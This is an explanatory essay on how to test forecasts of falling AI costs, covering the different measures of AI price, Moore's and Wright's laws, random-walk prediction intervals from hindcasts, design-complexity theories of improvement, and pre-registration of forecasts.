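# Testing forecasts of AI costs and learning rates against new data

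## What a forecast of AI costs claims

The price of using AI has fallen very quickly, and most forecasts extrapolate from that fall. An analyst fits a curve to past prices and extends it to predict future ones. The curve may relate price to time, so that the price falls by some factor each year, or to total production, so that the price falls by some percentage each time that total doubles. The second method dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. Testing either kind of forecast means comparing it with prices the analyst had not seen, which only works if the analyst has made clear what would count as a miss.

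Suppose someone forecasts that the price of a given test score will fall fivefold in a year. This is fairly cautious, since *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that prices fell by a factor of five to ten a year. If the score costs a dollar today, the predicted price is 20 cents. If the cheapest model a year from now reaches it for 30 cents, the forecast was strictly wrong, but hardly anyone who makes such a forecast means exactly 20 cents. The forecaster could also say that they had a different test in mind, that the 30 cents leaves out a bulk discount, or that the price per word did fall fivefold but the new model writes more words. A forecast that can be defended in this many ways can hardly fail, so its success doesn't mean much.

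### Which cost?

Many of the ways to explain away a failed forecast come from confusion over what it predicted. "AI costs" can refer to at least five different quantities, which do not rise and fall together.

The **price per token** is the easiest to look up. A token is a chunk of text, about four characters long, and providers charge for most AI services by the million tokens. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, points out that there is no single token price, though public indexes fell in the months before October 2026. The measured trend depends heavily on which models are included. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under 50 cents three years later. But Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year between January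 2025 and July 2026. Both can be true, since they cover different models and periods.

**Fixed-capability cost** is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a given test. The score can come from one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or from a combined scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that at the start of 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model scored just as well for $0.0004 a question.

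Roodman and Bye count the cost per question, which includes all the tokens the model uses to answer. An earlier Epoch AI study (2025) also held the score fixed but recorded the price per million tokens. The difference matters because a model can cost more per task even when a token price falls. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Anthropic cut one of its token charges by 75% with Claude Fable 5.1, but the model cost $3.69 per task on a standard set of tests, compared with $3.14 for its predecessor, because its answers and reasoning cost more.

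In Zhu's results, the rate at which prices fall depends heavily on the measure, even within one market. Posted prices for a given model fell by about 7% a year. After adjusting for the rising capability of the models on sale, the fall was about 40% a year. Zhu could not establish a quality-adjusted fall in the price per completed task, although the token counts behind that result come from a single measurement in mid-2026. A forecast that "AI prices" would fall by a third in a year could therefore be judged right using the capability-adjusted measure and wrong using posted prices.

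**Training compute for a fixed capability** is the number of arithmetic operations, not the amount of money, needed to train a model to a given level. Its fall over time, with hardware held constant, is called algorithmic progress. The name may mislead, since much of the gain may come from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues. Its best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reaches a similar median, but its estimates range from 2 to 400 times a year, and it calls the method quite unreliable. A forecast of algorithmic progress is much harder to check than a forecast of prices, because developers often do not publish how much compute they used.

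The **hardware price per unit of computation** falls far more slowly. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* shows that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, which means the price of a unit of computation has fallen by about a third each year.

The **cost of the largest training runs** is growing 3.5-fold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), because developers at the frontier use about five times more compute each year and cheaper chips offset only a little of that. AI can therefore become cheaper to use and reproduce in the same year that it becomes more expensive to advance.

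Some forecasts fit none of these. IT-Online's *90% drop in cost of 1trn-parameter LLM inference by 2030* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects inference (running a trained model) on a trillion-parameter model to cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. The forecast fixes the model's size but not its capability. It also covers providers' costs rather than customers' prices, and Gartner expects providers to keep part of the saving, so the forecast could be right even if customers' bills fell by much less than 90%.

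### Two laws

The simplest curve follows the calendar. Moore's law, in the generalized form that forecasters use for many technologies, is the hypothesis that unit cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = c · e^(−mt)

Here c is the starting cost, t is the time in years and m is the rate of decline. If the cost falls by a factor F each year, then m = ln F, and the cost halves every 12 · ln 2 / ln F months. Halving times are easier to compare by eye than annual factors.

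| Yearly factor | Fall in one year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | 33% | 21 months |
| 5 | 80% | 5.2 months |
| 10 | 90% | 3.6 months |
| 13 | 92% | 3.2 months |
| 40 | 97.5% | 2.3 months |

The first row is the pace of chips. The row for 13 is Roodman and Bye's average for fixed-capability cost, and the last row is Epoch AI's 2025 figure for matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond. Gartner forecasts a tenfold fall over five years, or a factor of about 1.6 a year and a halving time of about 18 months. That is closer to the pace of chips than to the rates for matching test scores.

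The other curve follows experience. In 1936 the engineer Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction with every doubling of the total number built. Wright's law generalizes this to the hypothesis that unit cost falls as a power of cumulative production X:

cost = a · X^(−b)

The graph of this relation is an experience curve. When X doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b), so it falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which is the learning rate. With b = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

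The term "learning rate" can mislead readers from machine learning, where it usually means the step size used in training a neural network. "Learning curve" is also ambiguous. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) applies it both to Wright's aircraft and to the decline in a network's errors as its training data grows. The second curve shows how well a model performs, so a forecaster cannot get a price from it.

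The two laws look like rival theories. Under Moore's law the price falls because time passes, or because of things that happen steadily as time passes. Under Wright's law it falls because people make and use more of the product. But suppose that cumulative use itself grows exponentially at rate g, so that X = X₀ · e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = a · X₀^(−b) · e^(−bgt)

which is Moore's law with m = b · g. An analyst who has only a series of prices and dates can fit either law equally well.

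Noise in costs does not make the two laws easier to tell apart. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) credit Sahal (1979) with the basic result and extend it to costs that fluctuate from year to year. If experience grows at a constant rate, forecasts from the two laws have the same expected error as well as the same central path. The forecasts would differ if production growth sped up and slowed down a lot, but in most of the paper's data on 51 products and technologies, cumulative production followed a fairly smooth exponential.

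The laws' predictions differ if growth changes. If a chip shortage halved the growth rate of use, the rate of price decline would also halve under Wright's law but stay the same under Moore's law. This is why Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law just as good for business as usual and Wright's law more useful for policy, provided that experience causes the fall in cost. That is a big assumption, because if buyers respond strongly to price, cheaper AI leads to more use, and the curve would appear even if use had no effect on cost.

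### What counts as experience?

Wright could count aircraft, but it is much less clear what to count for AI, and the choice changes the learning rate. If the cost of reaching a given test score falls fivefold a year, then m = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. If cumulative use triples each year, then g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and b = m/g ≈ 1.46, which gives a learning rate of about 64%. If cumulative use instead grows tenfold each year, the same fall in cost gives b ≈ 0.70 and a learning rate of about 38%.

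This range is plausible. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Tom's Hardware reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in a year, but doesn't give a source for the figure. If the cumulative totals grew at those rates, the fivefold fall in price would imply a learning rate of about 70% based on cumulative computing power sold and about 29% based on cumulative tokens used.

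An AI learning rate therefore can't be tested until the forecaster says how experience is measured. No published estimate appears to use cumulative tokens or cumulative compute. Zhu's review of earlier work on inference prices lists many results as yearly declines, and Epoch AI also fits its hardware trend against time. These are all estimates of m, and converting them into a learning rate requires an assumption about g.

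Hardware offers a small hint of what a test might look like, because the growth of chip sales has changed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. A simple reading of Wright's law implies that improvements in performance per dollar should also have slowed. Instead, they were almost flat until mid-2024 and then sped up sharply. This is weak evidence because Wright's law depends on cumulative production, which moves more smoothly than quarterly sales. The series also has only twelve quarters, and much of the jump came from a single generation of Nvidia chips.

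### Points, ranges and components

"Fivefold in a year" is a point forecast, a single number that will almost always be wrong by some amount. Lafond and colleagues observe that forecasters who use experience curves typically give only a point forecast, and that it is then generally unclear whether an error is large or small. A prediction interval addresses this by giving a range that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. Suppose the forecaster had given an 80% chance that the price would fall by between threefold and eightfold. A price of 30 cents would be inside that range, but 40 cents would be outside it. One miss would not discredit the method, because well-calibrated 80% intervals should miss about one time in five. Testing the method means checking coverage over many forecasts, which is the share of later observations that fall inside their intervals.

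Published ranges often describe only the uncertainty in the average past growth rate. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66% around its 49% figure for chips is one example. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and the next year's gain was 91%. Both gains lie outside the interval, but neither contradicts it, because it doesn't cover growth in a single year. A prediction interval has to allow for these swings as well as the uncertain trend, and it has to widen as the forecast reaches further ahead. Farmer and Lafond give an error formula that quantifies this.

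Forecasts also differ in how many components they model. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and warned that the largest would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. This forecast extrapolates the trend without explaining why costs rise. A model with two components can also forecast cost growth. Training compute grows 5 times a year and chips deliver 1.49 times more compute per dollar each year, so costs should grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI now reports. If that forecast fails, an analyst can check compute and chip prices separately to see which was wrong, although errors in opposite directions can also cancel and make the forecast correct by accident.

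Gartner's forecast combines even more factors, including better chips, better model design, higher chip utilization and specialised hardware for inference. It has two scenarios, one for cutting-edge chips and one for a blend of available chips, with considerably higher costs in the second. The forecast gives no probabilities for these scenarios, so a result between them would not show whether Gartner had been too confident.

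## How a forecast gets its error bounds

To put a probability on a range of future prices, a forecaster needs to know how wrong similar forecasts have been. New forecasts take years to check, so researchers use hindcasts. They pick a past date, fit a curve using only the data available by then, and compare its predictions with what followed. This is a harder test than checking how well a curve fits the whole series, because a curve can pass close to every past price and still badly mispredict prices a year later.

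### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran the first large test of this kind in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They gathered yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. From each of a series of dates, they fitted six proposed laws to the data from all earlier years and forecast the costs in later ones. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs, so predicting double the true cost counts the same as predicting half of it.

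| Law | What drives the cost | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, somewhat worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
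| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Good fit to past data, poor forecasts |

The errors from Nordhaus's law were so large and inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final ranking. They attributed the errors to overfitting, because the extra variable had let the curve fit chance variation in the old data. Wright's law ranked first, but its lead over Moore's law was only on the border of statistical significance. Wright's law also had an advantage in the test because it predicts cost from cumulative production, and it was given the actual production level, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

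Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so switching laws will rarely make a forecast accurate for a technology whose costs are erratic. Errors also grew with the forecast horizon. The square root of the logarithmic error rose roughly linearly, by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew faster than linearly.

Nagy and colleagues used this pattern to put a range around a forecast for home solar electricity, using data up to 2009. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. These ranges show the typical size of an error, but not the probability that the actual value will fall within them.

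### Log cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supplied the missing probabilities by changing the model of how costs move. An ordinary regression treats each year's cost as a point on a trend line plus a temporary deviation. If a shortage pushes the price 20% above the line, the regression expects the price to be back on the line next year. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that shocks last, so next year's price starts from wherever this year's price ended up:

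y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, and μ is the drift, or average change in y per period. The drift is negative when costs fall. The last term, n(t), is a random shock drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. Statisticians call this process a random walk with drift.

The forecaster knows neither μ nor K and has to estimate both from the last m changes in cost. The estimated drift is the average of those changes. When the forecaster adds the changes up, all the prices in between cancel out:

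estimated μ = (y(t) − y(t−m)) / m

The trend estimate depends only on the first and last prices in the window, so one unusual price at either end will change the slope of the whole forecast. K is estimated from the spread of the price changes around their average.

To forecast τ periods ahead, the forecaster starts at today's log cost and adds τ times the estimated drift. The actual log cost will be today's value, plus τ times the true drift, plus τ new shocks. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

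error = τ · (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Each future shock has variance K², and the shocks are independent, so together they contribute τK². The average of m past changes has variance K²/m. Multiplying that average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two contributions add up:

**error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)**

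The first term, τ, comes from the new shocks that accumulate before the forecast date, and more past data won't shrink it. The second, τ²/m, comes from not knowing the true drift. It shrinks as the record gets longer but grows with the square of the horizon, so a small error in the trend matters much more in a ten-year forecast than in a one-year forecast. The two terms are equal when τ = m, which means the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back.

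Estimating K adds uncertainty. If the sample has only a few changes, they may happen to vary less than usual, which makes the interval too narrow. The standard remedy is to replace the normal distribution with the Student distribution, which has fatter tails when data are few. With six changes, a 90% interval extends 2.015 standard deviations either way under the Student distribution, compared with 1.645 under the normal.

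### Pooling the errors

The formula's accuracy depends on the underlying model, and a single technology yields too few independent forecasts to test that model. To solve this, Farmer and Lafond divided each hindcast error by the estimated K and by the square root of (τ + τ²/m). If the model is right, the results follow the same Student distribution for every technology and at every horizon. An error for transistors one year ahead can then be pooled with an error for milk twenty years ahead.

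Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts of past costs at horizons of up to 20 years, basing each on only the five preceding changes in cost. Successive forecasts share much of their data, so their errors are not independent. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated many artificial copies of the whole dataset to see how much the results would vary by chance.

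The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks tend to persist, so an unusually good year makes another good year more likely. Averaging prices over a year is enough to create this effect. Farmer and Lafond allowed for it by letting each change include a fraction θ of the previous period's shock. For long horizons and long records, this multiplies the error variance by approximately (1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²). Setting θ to 0.63 matched the observed errors and makes the variance about 1.9 times as large. With that correction, the pooled errors fitted the Student distribution well.

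This agreement is less independent than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 to match the size of the same errors. Still, adjusting one number can do little to fit thousands of forecasts at twenty horizons. A bigger worry is that the estimates of θ for individual technologies averaged only 0.25, which was inconsistent with the pooled errors. The two values should be similar if the model is right, which Farmer and Lafond say they cannot establish.

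The selection of technologies also involved some hindsight. The 13 excluded technologies include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through the record would not have known which technologies would go on to improve, so the bounds may be somewhat too optimistic for a new one. Even among the technologies that were kept, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast, although this bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. The errors do include the effects of any breaks in trend, because the hindcasts spanned them.

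Farmer and Lafond also tried longer records, up to 16 past changes per forecast, and the errors shrank about as much as expected if each technology's drift were constant. This favours using all the available data. AI price series are too short to check whether the same holds for them.

### Does Wright's law give tighter bounds?

Wright's law uses more information than Moore's, so it might be expected to produce narrower intervals. Lafond and colleagues tested this by rewriting it in the same form, as a statement about changes:

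change in log cost = −b · (change in log cumulative production) + shock

They then derived the error variance as before. The term for new shocks is still τ. The term for the uncertain slope becomes the square of the total future increase in log cumulative production, divided by the sum of the squares of its past yearly increases. When cumulative production grows at a constant rate, this term reduces to τ²/m, so the two laws have the same expected error.

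The formula also covers changes in growth. If cumulative use of AI has been tripling every year and starts to grow ninefold a year, its growth rate in logarithms doubles. The second term then quadruples, which widens the interval, because any error in b applies to twice as much growth. Uneven growth in the past narrows the interval because it lets the forecaster estimate more precisely how costs respond to production.

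Cumulative production usually grows smoothly, though, because each year's output is added to a much larger total. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation in which the variance of growth in cumulative production equals the variance of growth in yearly production times tanh(g/2), where g is the growth rate. When production grows 10% a year, the variance for cumulative production is only about 5% of the variance for yearly production. If production triples every year, it would be about half, provided the approximation holds at such speeds, because the latest year then makes up most of the total. AI might therefore be better than most industries for telling the two laws apart, if companies published the production figures.

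In the hindcasts, Wright's law and Moore's law usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law did slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. For solar panels, the estimated yearly volatility was 0.145 under Wright's law and 0.153 under Moore's, so the Wright's law interval is about 5% narrower. That gain depends on knowing future production exactly, as Lafond and colleagues assumed in all their tests. Uncertainty about how many panels people will install could easily cancel it.

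### A one-year interval for an AI price

Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst has recorded the price of a fixed AI capability every six months and has seven observations, which give six changes. The natural logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.805 every six months, equivalent to a fivefold fall in price each year. The standard deviation of the changes was 0.5, so a six-month change within one standard deviation of the average would be between a 1.4-fold and a 3.7-fold fall.

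One year is two periods, so τ = 2 and m = 6. The error variance is 0.5² × (2 + 4/6) = 0.667, and its square root is 0.816. Multiplying that by 2.015 gives a margin of 1.65 on either side of the central forecast. The central forecast is a fall of 1.61 in the log price, so the 90% interval runs from a rise of 0.04 to a fall of 3.25. If the capability costs a dollar today, the central forecast is 20 cents, and the interval runs from $1.04 down to just under 4 cents, a 26-fold fall from today's price.

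This range is far wider than most people would guess from a series that has been falling fivefold a year. The forecaster in the earlier example, who gave an 80% chance to a fall of between threefold and eightfold, would have been badly overconfident with these data, because the formula's 80% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 17-fold.

| Horizon | Central forecast | 90% interval | Share of variance from the uncertain trend |
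|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2-fold fall | 33% rise to 6.6-fold fall | 14% |
| 1 year | 5-fold fall | 4% rise to 26-fold fall | 25% |
| 2 years | 25-fold fall | 1.9-fold to 340-fold fall | 40% |
| 3 years | 125-fold fall | 3.8-fold to 4,100-fold fall | 50% |

As the forecast extends further ahead, the direction of the price becomes easier to predict, but its level becomes harder. After six months, random variation could easily hide the downward trend. After three years, the expected fall is large enough that the interval excludes a price rise, but the interval's upper bound is more than a thousand times its lower bound.

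More data would narrow the one-year interval only modestly. With twelve changes instead of six and the same volatility, it would run from a 1.3-fold to a 20-fold fall. Even if the analyst knew the drift and volatility exactly, it would still run from 1.6-fold to 16-fold because of the noise in the coming year.

The interval in the example may also be too narrow. Correcting for persistent shocks with θ = 0.63 widens it to a range from a 41% rise to a 35-fold fall. However, this value of θ comes from yearly data and may not suit half-yearly prices, and the formula is only approximate for such a short series.

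The assumed volatility could be too low as well. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies whose costs fall faster also have less predictable costs, and they fitted this relationship with both a straight line and a power law. For a fivefold yearly fall, the power law gives a yearly volatility of 0.71, or 0.5 per half-year. The straight line gives 1.24, which would widen the interval to run from a more than threefold price rise to a 90-fold fall. Both volatilities are extrapolations, since costs fell by a little over half each year for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data.

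### The error of a slope

The confidence interval of a fitted slope, like Epoch AI's range for chip performance, covers only the uncertainty in the average rate of change. In the example, the standard error of the average change is 0.5/√6, or 0.204 per half-year, so the 90% confidence interval for the trend is a 2.2-fold to 11-fold fall per year.

An analyst who used this range as a forecast would expect next year's price to be between 9 and 45 cents. If the price were 60 cents, the analyst might announce that the trend had broken, although 60 cents is well within the prediction interval. The slope's interval includes only the τ²/m term, which here accounts for a quarter of the variance, so under the random-walk model it would contain next year's price about 64% of the time, not 90%.

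More data makes this mistake worse. With 24 half-yearly changes, the analyst would know the trend much better, so the slope's interval would shrink. But the coming year would be just as noisy, and the supposed 90% interval would contain the price only about 36% of the time.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calibrates a model of AI progress using an estimate that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. The estimate comes from 231 language models and has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, meaning the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 per year.

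A slope's standard error may understate the uncertainty in the slope itself. The usual regression formula assumes that deviations from the line are independent. If shocks accumulate, prices can stay above or below the line for years, and the series contains less information about the trend than the same number of independent points would. Intervals based on a regression's residuals have a similar problem, and Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which they were too narrow. Hindcasts avoid this because they measure errors on data that wasn't used to fit the curve.

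### Bounds from a theory of design

All these bounds assume that future errors will resemble past ones. A theory of why costs fall could instead set a limit on how quickly a technology can improve, given the way it is built. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) proposed such a theory, building on earlier models by Muth and by Auerswald and colleagues.

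They picture a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost, which together add up to the total. Changing one component also changes the costs of others that depend on it. A lighter engine, for instance, may need a different mounting. The simulation improves the technology by blind trial and error:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find every component that a change to it would affect, including itself. These form a cluster of d components.
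3. Draw new random costs for the whole cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before. Otherwise, discard them.

Progress slows because improvements become rarer and smaller as the cost falls. Take a single component whose cost c lies between 0 and 1, with new costs drawn evenly from that range. The chance that a new cost is lower than the old one is c, and a successful draw halves the cost on average, so the expected fall per attempt is c × c/2. In the long run, the cost is proportional to one over the number of attempts.

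With d connected components, the new costs must beat the old ones as a group, which is much less likely. The chance of success is proportional to c^(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to find cheap versions of a single component. Suppose γ = 1 and the cost has dropped to a tenth of its starting value. The chance of success is then a tenth of what it was for an isolated component, but only a thousandth for a cluster of three. Working this through gives a power law of the same shape as Wright's:

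cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Real components differ in how many others they affect, so McNerney and colleagues replace d with d*, the design complexity. A component can get cheaper through a change to itself or to any other component that affects it, and it improves most easily through whichever of these has the smallest cluster. The component for which this smallest cluster is largest is the hardest to improve, and this bottleneck eventually determines how fast the whole technology improves. The size of that cluster is d*.

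If attempts rise in proportion to cumulative production, the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−1/(γd*)). This gives 50% when γd* is 1, about 29% when it is 2, and about 21% when it is 3, which is close to the 20% often reported in studies of manufacturing. Since every component affects at least its own cost, d* can't be less than 1. If γ is also at least 1, as it is for the cost distributions that McNerney and colleagues mainly have in mind, no technology can have a learning rate above 50%.

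Under this limit, AI costs can't fall by a larger factor than cumulative attempts to reduce them grow. If the price falls fivefold in a year, cumulative attempts must grow at least fivefold. The 70% learning rate calculated earlier from a fivefold fall in price and the growth in computing power sold would break the limit, while the 29% rate based on tokens would not. Neither result is much of a test of the theory, because nobody has counted attempts to make AI cheaper, and there is no particular reason to expect them to grow at the same rate as computing power or tokens.

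In the model, a technology's design also affects how much its costs fluctuate. McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components each, running each one 50,000 times. When four components shared the worst bottleneck, costs fell fairly steadily because the components' fluctuations averaged out. When one component was much harder to improve than the rest, costs stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. A forecaster who estimated volatility during one of the flat periods would draw an interval that was much too narrow. This may not be common in practice, since Farmer and Lafond looked for unusually frequent large errors in their hindcasts and found little evidence of them.

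### What would refute the theory

Engineers can record which components affect which others in a grid called a design structure matrix, then calculate d* from it. The theory predicts that the exponent b will be inversely proportional to d* across technologies, and that b will rise if a redesign makes a technology's limiting components less dependent on each other.

A single technology could hardly refute the predicted inverse relationship between d* and b, because γ is difficult to measure. It depends on both how hard the problem is and how good inventors are at solving it, so a defender could explain almost any mismatch by choosing a different γ. A fair test needs many technologies, and it has to assume that γ is similar for all of them or that the differences average out. If such a test found no inverse relationship, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The tester would still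 have to choose a stand-in for the number of attempts and decide how finely to divide each design, since a matrix of whole subsystems can give a different d* from a matrix of individual parts.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, extended the idea to explain exponential improvement over time. In their simulation, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, so the pool of ideas grows exponentially at a rate K′, and every technology draws on the same pool. A technology with more interactions can use fewer of the ideas. Its performance then improves at this rate:

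improvement rate = A · K′ / d

Here d is the average number of components that a change affects, not the bottleneck value d*, and A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in the design. For example, shrinking a transistor improves computations per unit of volume by at least the third power of the change in size, while an engine's power per unit of volume changes at most roughly in proportion to its size.

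Basnet and Magee consider values of d from 1 to about 6 reasonable, which would allow a sixfold difference in improvement rates. The rates they wanted to explain ranged from 3% to 65% a year, a 22-fold difference, so A has to account for the rest. Their model also implies that faster technologies have noisier trends, as Farmer and Lafond had found. But they know K′ only approximately, so the equation is better at comparing technologies than at predicting the speed of any one of them, and it gives no usable upper bound for a particular forecast.

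Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, ran the first broad test of the effect of interactions. They relied on patents because they found only one design matrix for a technology whose improvement rate they knew. They took about 100 of the most-cited patents in each of 27 fields. After reading a sample, they chose six word stems, such as "prevent" and "overcom", that tended to appear where inventors described conflicts between parts or unwanted side effects. They used the number of times these stems occurred per 100,000 words as a rough measure of d.

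Fields with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the count explains about 31% of the variation between fields. The correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random selections of 14 fields, but these selections overlap heavily, so they are not independent tests. The result moderately supports the idea that interactions slow improvement. Its support for the exact formula is much weaker, because the test assumes that the word count is proportional to d, and patent writing styles may differ between fields for other reasons.

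Nobody appears to have measured d* for an AI system, and it is not obvious how to do so. If the components are the chips, the serving software and the model, engineers can often improve one without changing the others, which suggests a low d*. But within a trained model almost everything interacts, and changing one input can alter the weight the model puts on all the rest, which suggests a very high d*. The theory also requires the total cost to be the sum of the components' costs, but the cost of answering a question is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. For now, the only error bounds available for AI costs come from past forecast errors.

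## Fixing the forecast before the data arrive

A prediction interval tests a forecast only if the forecaster can't later change what it applies to. The forecaster who gave an 80% chance that a price would fall by a factor of three to eight in a year could still decide, once the year is over, which test to use, which models to count and which price to look up. Pre-registration prevents this by having the forecaster write down the forecast and the rules for collecting the data and scoring the forecast, then file them somewhere that records the date, before anyone knows the outcome.

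### How choices multiply

Suppose, as an invented example, that two tests measure the capability equally well. The provider has started to offer half-price processing for work that can wait. The cheapest model that reaches the required score is a preview version, which the provider may withdraw. Reasonable analysts could disagree about which test to use, whether the half-price offer counts and whether the preview does. Their choices lead to eight different results:

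| | Preview counts | Preview excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Test A, standard price | 7-fold fall (hit) | 5-fold fall (hit) |
| Test A, half-price offer | 14-fold fall (too fast) | 10-fold fall (too fast) |
| Test B, standard price | 2.5-fold fall (too slow) | 1.8-fold fall (too slow) |
| Test B, half-price offer | 5-fold fall (hit) | 3.6-fold fall (hit) |

The forecaster can report a success, and a critic can report that the forecast was too high or too low, without either doing anything that looks unreasonable. The choice of start date and curve also changes the forecast itself, so with three possible start dates and two curves, the eight tests become 48.

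Those 48 results would be closely related, so they would offer fewer chances to find a favorable result than 48 independent tests. But even a few chances matter. Suppose a poor method produces 80% intervals that contain the price only 30% of the time. A forecaster who can choose among five independent tests has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one hit. Similarly, a critic who can choose among five independent tests of a method with well-calibrated 90% intervals has a 41% chance of finding at least one miss.

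In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) distinguish prediction, which tests an idea on new data, from "postdiction", which uses known data to form an explanation. Both are useful, but even honest people easily mistake postdiction for prediction. Once they know an outcome, they tend to think they would have expected it, and they may misremember what they set out to test. Vague predictions make this worse. Nosek and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, finds that one of five measures improved, and then decides that this measure was the relevant one. The forecast "AI prices will keep falling" leaves at least as much room to choose a measure afterward.

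The problem remains even if the analyst calculates only one of the 48 results. If the data had looked different, the analyst might have chosen a different test, and nobody can say afterwards how many other tests the analyst could have chosen. The statisticians Gelman and Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

The evidence that pre-registration improves research is mixed. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of clinical trials in which positive results were much rarer after registration became compulsory, but they acknowledge that there is too little experimental evidence. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. *The case for formal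 methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference doesn't require pre-registration. Publishing all 48 results would give readers much of the same protection, but they would have to trust that the list was complete.

### Registering a prediction in two stages

Machine-learning researchers already test their models on data they set aside beforehand, but *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) shows why they still need pre-registration. It describes an earlier study of how far posts spread on social media. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten reposts was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because few posts do. With the same data and the same kind of model, predictions of the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

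Hofman and colleagues propose registering a study in two stages. Before fitting anything, researchers record the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the measure of success and the baselines to beat. After fitting the model but before testing it, they record its details and any changes to the plan. For a cost forecast, the first stage would fix what counts as the price, and the second would fix the curve and its interval. This order prevents the forecaster from trying several definitions of the price and keeping the one with the smoothest history.

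Six doctoral students tried the template on a task that gave them 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had to be reminded to commit to a plan instead of listing options. One later came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, half described steps that involved going back to the test data, which would make the final score too optimistic unless they reported it. The trial was tiny, but it suggests that a form alone won't stop people from adjusting their methods after a bad result.

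### Why hindcasts are weaker evidence

The error bounds in the previous section came from hindcasts, and whoever designs a hindcast already knows what happened later. This hindsight affected Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies and their correction for persistent shocks. Someone who now hindcasts AI prices starting from 2024 knows that prices fell steeply and which benchmarks remained in use.

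Forecasters who haven't seen the test data may still have learned something about it from related data. Nosek and colleagues describe a political scientist who plans to test whether religious people volunteer more, using a dataset in which she has already seen that political ideology correlates with charitable giving. She hasn't looked at religion or volunteering, but she can guess the answer. Likewise, an analyst who has watched token prices fall can guess roughly what happened to the price of a fixed capability.

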